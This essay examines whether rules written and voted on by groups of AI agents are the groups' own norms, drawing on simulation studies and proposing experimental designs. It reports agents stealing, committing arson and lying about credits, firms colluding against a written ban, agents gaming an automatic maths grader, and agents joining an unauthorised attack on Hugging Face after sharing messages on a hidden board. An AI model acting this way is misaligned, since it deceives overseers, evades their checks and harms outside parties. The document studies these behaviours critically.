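The experimenter would then test one agent at a time, holding the majority constant by replacing the other nine with scripts that always followed the rule. Each agent would have something to gain by breaking the rule. It would first learn that the others no longer punished breaches. In later trials, it would learn that the group had repealed the rule, or that the server was now fast enough for everyone. For a rule the group had made itself, the source would lose its authority if the agent discovered that a script had miscounted the votes and most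 of the group had voted against it.

Any new message might affect what an agent does, so the experiment would also need comparison trials with a message of the same length about something irrelevant, such as a change to the server's name. Suppose an agent follows the rule in 90% of trials after an irrelevant message, in 88% after learning that punishment has stopped, and in 30% after a repeal. With 100 trials of each kind, chance could easily explain the two-point difference, but not the 60-point one. Similar drops after the miscounted vote and the new server would make it hard to explain the agent's behavior by penalties, conformity or habit.

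The experimenter would still have to rule out that the agent is simply obeying the latest message. In some trials, the agent could find a record of the group's vote to end the rule, with no instruction attached. In others, an outsider could post a notice that the rule no longer applied. An agent guided by the group's rule should stop following it after the vote but not after the outsider's notice.

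## Rules and records that AI agents write for each other, and whose norms they are

An AI agent can write a line at the top of a file that guides other agents it never interacts with. Researchers have run groups of AI agents that leave notes for their successors, vote on laws and post messages to one another. But such a record may not be the group's own norm, because the agents may ignore it, or they may follow it even though its content came from the model's training, an assigned role or the operator's instructions.

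### Notes that outlast their authors

Researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin built the simulated world in *TerraLingua* (2026). Its agents search a grid for food, which gives them energy. They die when their energy runs out or they reach a fixed age, and they can spend energy to produce offspring. Each agent sees only what is nearby and carries a short note to itself from one step to the next. An agent can also leave a text on the grid, which the researchers call an artifact. Any agent that later enters the same square reads the text and can edit, move or destroy it.

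Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) quotes some of these artifacts, including directions, farewells from agents near the end of their lives and an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could supposedly activate to transfer 10 units of energy. An artifact is only text, so the hub could work only if agents that read it gave one another energy themselves.

Later agents did act on some artifacts. One agent left path markers to find its way around, and others used them to navigate and gather food. An agent that ignores these markers may take longer to find food, but it doesn't break a rule.

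Agents also wrote artifacts that gave orders. Late in one run, a "command beacon" ordered all agents to report to a particular square and threatened "decisive action" against any that didn't. About 60 steps later a declaration of autonomy appeared, then several manifestos for freedom, and then a new mandate that threatened destruction for unauthorized collaboration. *TerraLingua* presents this as a cycle of command, resistance and renewed enforcement. The texts alone can't establish that, because agents could have written all of them without anyone going to the square or being punished for staying away.

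One agent's message is more promising. At step 398, an agent whose name marks it as a descendant of earlier ones announced that it was collecting food for a shared pool "as part of the rotation schedule". It described its own conduct as following a shared rule. However, it was heading for high-value food, which it had reason to collect anyway. If an agent went hungry because it wasn't its turn, that would be much better evidence.

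The artifacts probably got their form from the agents' training. On a grid with only food and one another, the agents produced resource guides, contribution templates and scheduled check-ins, which resemble the routines of a human office. The researchers trace differences between runs to particular innovations, which suggests that each group's history also mattered. But they relied on a language model, the "AI Anthropologist", to read the logs, label behavior and infer which artifacts descended from which. Because that model was trained on human history, it may label behavior as governance whenever agents use political language.

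### Laws passed by vote

A vote is better evidence of what a group has adopted than a manifesto is. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated worlds for 15 days. In four of the worlds, all the agents ran on the same model, with a different model for each world. The agents in the fifth ran on a mixture of those four models. All five worlds had the same roles, starting conditions and rules. Agents could punch one another, steal credits and burn buildings, but the prompts and action descriptions called these actions criminal or illegal. The agents also received a five-article constitution, which they could amend if 70% of them agreed.

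The worlds turned out very differently. The crime totals for Grok and Gemini come from SAN's news report on the study, *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*.

| World | Punches, thefts and arson | Articles added to the constitution | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 32 | 10 |
| Gemini | 683 | 12 | 10 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Few | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 237 | 15 | 3 |

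In the Claude world, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favor. SAN reports this as ten agents agreeing 98% of the time, but the figure covers only the votes they cast, an average of 5.7 per proposal. The proposer's support counted automatically, so a proposal passed once six others voted for it. If voting then stopped, the remaining three agents never had to take a position. Still, agents cast only about seven votes against proposals, although the prompt told them not to simply vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues themselves place the result in a "rubber-stamp" band.

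Many of the laws also resemble text that the agents had received at the start:

| Law or subject of a law | What the agents had already read |
|---|---|
| A tax on inactive agents, proposed by Flora | Flora's role description: the economy should punish inaction |
| A rule that research claims must be testable | The constitution: a discovery needs a verifiable artifact or a repeatable demonstration |
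| Accountability for wagers | Kade's role description: wager resources and bet publicly on predictions |

Even the agents' lawmaking came partly from the company. The constitution made civic participation compulsory, and an agent could restore its falling "Influence" score by getting a proposal accepted. But agents in the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds had the same incentives and added no articles, so lawmaking also depended on which model the agents used.

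Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that whether agents complied with the new articles is a separate question from whether they passed them. A system agent outside the group of ten carried out whatever the town hall approved, so a tax on inactive agents could take effect without any of the ten believing that inactive agents ought to pay. The best sign that a law influenced conduct is that some Claude agents deliberately spread false claims as declared experiments on the others, which Akkil and colleagues say the articles on testable claims rewarded. But the prompts had also urged every agent to run experiments, so it is unclear how much the articles contributed.

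Votes may not express support for a rule either. In the academic study *NomicLaw*, language models proposed rules for legal cases, justified them and voted on one another's proposals. They formed alliances and betrayed trust, so a vote could reflect loyalty to the proposer. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes, though Akkil and colleagues could verify only one completed trade there. In the mixed world, an agent that received credits for its vote refunded them and publicly rejected the deal. The constitution asked agents to vote independently but didn't mention bribes, so the agent's objection probably came from training.

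### Breaches in the company's worlds

The role descriptions also help explain the crimes. In the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day, and Anchor hit back. Blackbox had instructions to "take what you can", and Anchor had instructions to use physical confrontations to create real stakes. Agents with the same roles in the Claude world committed no crimes. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and found the same broad pattern for each model. This suggests that the Claude agents already had their restraint when they entered the world, since a norm that depended on each group's history should have varied more between runs of the same world.

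Despite that restraint, the researchers confirmed 18 cases of deception in the Claude world. In almost all of them, an agent claimed to have no credits and asked others for some when the ledger showed that it had credits left. It is uncertain whether this broke a rule the agents had been given. Fortune (2026) reported that all the agents were forbidden to deceive, and Akkil and colleagues include such a ban in their description of the experiment. But the prompts and constitution they reproduce don't contain the ban, and elsewhere they list lying among conduct that breaks no explicit rule.

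Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions in their own world, but in only 0.4% in a world they shared with agents run by other models. Akkil and colleagues attribute this difference to the norms of the surrounding population. Roles may partly explain it, because Grok ran only three of the ten characters in the mixed world, and the belligerent Anchor wasn't one of them.

They cite a Claude agent, Kade, as an example of drift in the other direction. Kade threatened Flora, a Gemini agent, and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the shared library twice each. The threat listed these fires and 27 burned buildings in all, so Kade may have been punishing arson. If so, the thefts are evidence that Kade took the ban on arson seriously, not that it had adopted arsonists' norms.

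Emergence AI, the startup behind the study, released a sequel in September 2026. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the company ran seven worlds for 16 days and exposed the agents to phishing and misinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted a false claim without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. A sanction based on a false accusation can still enforce a norm, as wrongful convictions do. But we would need to know which rule the agents thought the victim had broken to count this vote as enforcement.

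Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* presents the first study as an illustration of what the company's platform can reveal, and dramatic results make the platform look more valuable. The company has released its prompts and logs, so outsiders can check the vote counts and compare the laws with the role descriptions. Its interpretations deserve less trust, because Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per world and chose the labels for each outcome themselves. They make no statistical claims about the models.

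### A written rule with and without penalties

Every world in the company's study had the same prohibitions, so we can't tell from its results whether writing them down made any difference. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without written prohibitions in a simulated market. Two agents each ran a firm and were told to maximize profit. They repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and the more they made of a product, the lower its price. They couldn't talk, but both could profit if each left one product mostly to the other.

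The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, nothing forbade the firms to divide the market. In the second, their prompts contained a written prohibition. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs of division and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and eventually suspension. Firms could earn relief by competing again. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing each market with what competing firms would produce.

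| | No rule | Written prohibition | Rule with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The prohibition made little difference on average, but its effect varied between models. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Penalties reduced the average grade for every pairing.

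Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result by saying that penalties deter collusion if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability of a penalty, S is the expected loss if one comes and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns a firm an extra 100 and brings a penalty half the time, the penalty must cost at least 200 to deter it. Under this condition, penalties can deter an agent that doesn't accept the rule, so these firms could be like Holmes's bad man. The firms also kept offending, as the program issued 427 fines and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty.

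The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of penalties. Firms in the third condition also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover it, so the reminders may have helped. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects. The program also fined firms for much the same patterns that the researchers used to grade collusion, so a firm that learned to avoid those patterns would score well even if it found another way to collude.

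In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that capable models may treat written principles as non-binding while they pursue hidden goals. The market experiment supports a less alarming explanation, because the prompt openly told the agents to maximize profit and most of them gave that instruction more weight than the prohibition. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, adds that a penalty works only if agents value what the institution controls. The researchers had made sure that the market agents valued profit, but a fine would not matter to an agent in the task log, which has no money and no instruction to acquire any.

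The researchers made all the rules in this experiment. The agents neither proposed nor enforced them, so the results concern how agents respond to an outside authority. But they suggest that a group of agents shouldn't expect its members to follow a rule just because the group wrote it down, if they gain by breaking it.

### Shared messages and unauthorized conduct

Agents can also influence one another through records that nobody approved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

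Those numbers don't establish that the messages guided the agents. Agents with similar training and the same task might have reached the same idea separately, and about 500 didn't join. An investigator would need to compare agents that had read the messages with similar agents that hadn't. Even if the messages guided the attack, they may have worked as information or encouragement. The messages would be evidence of a norm if agents had treated joining as something the others owed them, for example by criticizing those that stayed out.

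Import AI's *DeepMind’s cheating math agents; populist AI policies; and Forethought theorizes a nightwatchman* (2026) describes a case with clearer timing. A group of agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematics problems when one discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. The discovery spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. The shared record clearly affected what the agents did, but the researchers classed only 5% of them as converts, which hesitated and then cheated under competitive pressure. They classed 24% as whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and raised the alarm. If any norm was at work, it was probably the norm against cheating that the whistleblowers appealed to, and they could have learned it long before they joined the group.

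### How to find out where a norm came from

A rule can owe its content to several sources at once. An experimenter can separate them by changing one at a time:

| Possible source | What to change | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model | Groups make different rules |
| Assigned roles | The role descriptions | The rule disappears or another agent proposes it |
| The operator | The starting rules and incentives | The rule changes with them |
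| The group's own history | Nothing, only run the group again | Groups with identical starts make different rules |

Akkil and colleagues changed the model, so their results are mainly evidence about training. They could test where the inactivity tax came from by rerunning the Claude world with a role for Flora that didn't mention inaction. If no agent then proposed the tax, the idea came mostly from the company.

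The last row matters most for deciding whether a norm originated with the agents. Suppose 40 groups of ten agents run on the same model with the same prompts, and each group must decide when claims in a task log expire. If 38 groups choose "after an hour", the rule probably came from something they share. If the groups settle on many different rules and each keeps to its own, the differences must come from their histories. Each rule could have started with one agent's random choice, but human customs often begin by accident too.

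A norm's origin is easier to determine when the options are arbitrary than when the rule has an obvious purpose. The experimenter could have each group choose whether claims expire only at odd hours or only at even ones, after checking that an agent working alone picks each half the time. Ten agents choosing independently would all agree in only about one group in 500. If most groups became unanimous, some on odd hours and some on even, neither training nor chance could explain it. Failing this test doesn't prove that a norm is inherited, because a group might work out for itself that a particular hour suits its jobs.

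A norm of the group should also survive a change of members. The experimenter could replace the agents one by one until all ten original members were gone, keeping the written rule in half the groups and deleting it in the others. If the rule survived without the text, newcomers must have learned it from how the others behaved. If it survived only with the text, the group depended on the record to preserve it, as Ferraris's theory of social objects would predict. The experimenter could then swap the records of an odd-hours group and an even-hours group. If each group immediately adopted the other's rule, its members were following whatever the file contained, and an outsider could change their norms by editing it.

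TerraLingua comes closest to this test, since its agents die and their descendants read what they left. Emergence World never reached it. Agents in its mixed world approved a new resident called Lux and wrote it a welcome protocol and a letter, but Lux never arrived.

A group can make an inherited rule its own. If a new chess club copies another club's rulebook, the rules become its own because the members adopted them and can change them. The agents in the Claude world could also change their laws, and did so dozens of times, but the company gave them that power, wrote the procedure and supplied the administrator that carried out their decisions. Their laws are more like those of a student council, which may be sincerely made and even useful but apply only as far as the school allows. Responsibility gaps are also less of a worry in such a world, since the company could answer for the arrangement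 and end it.
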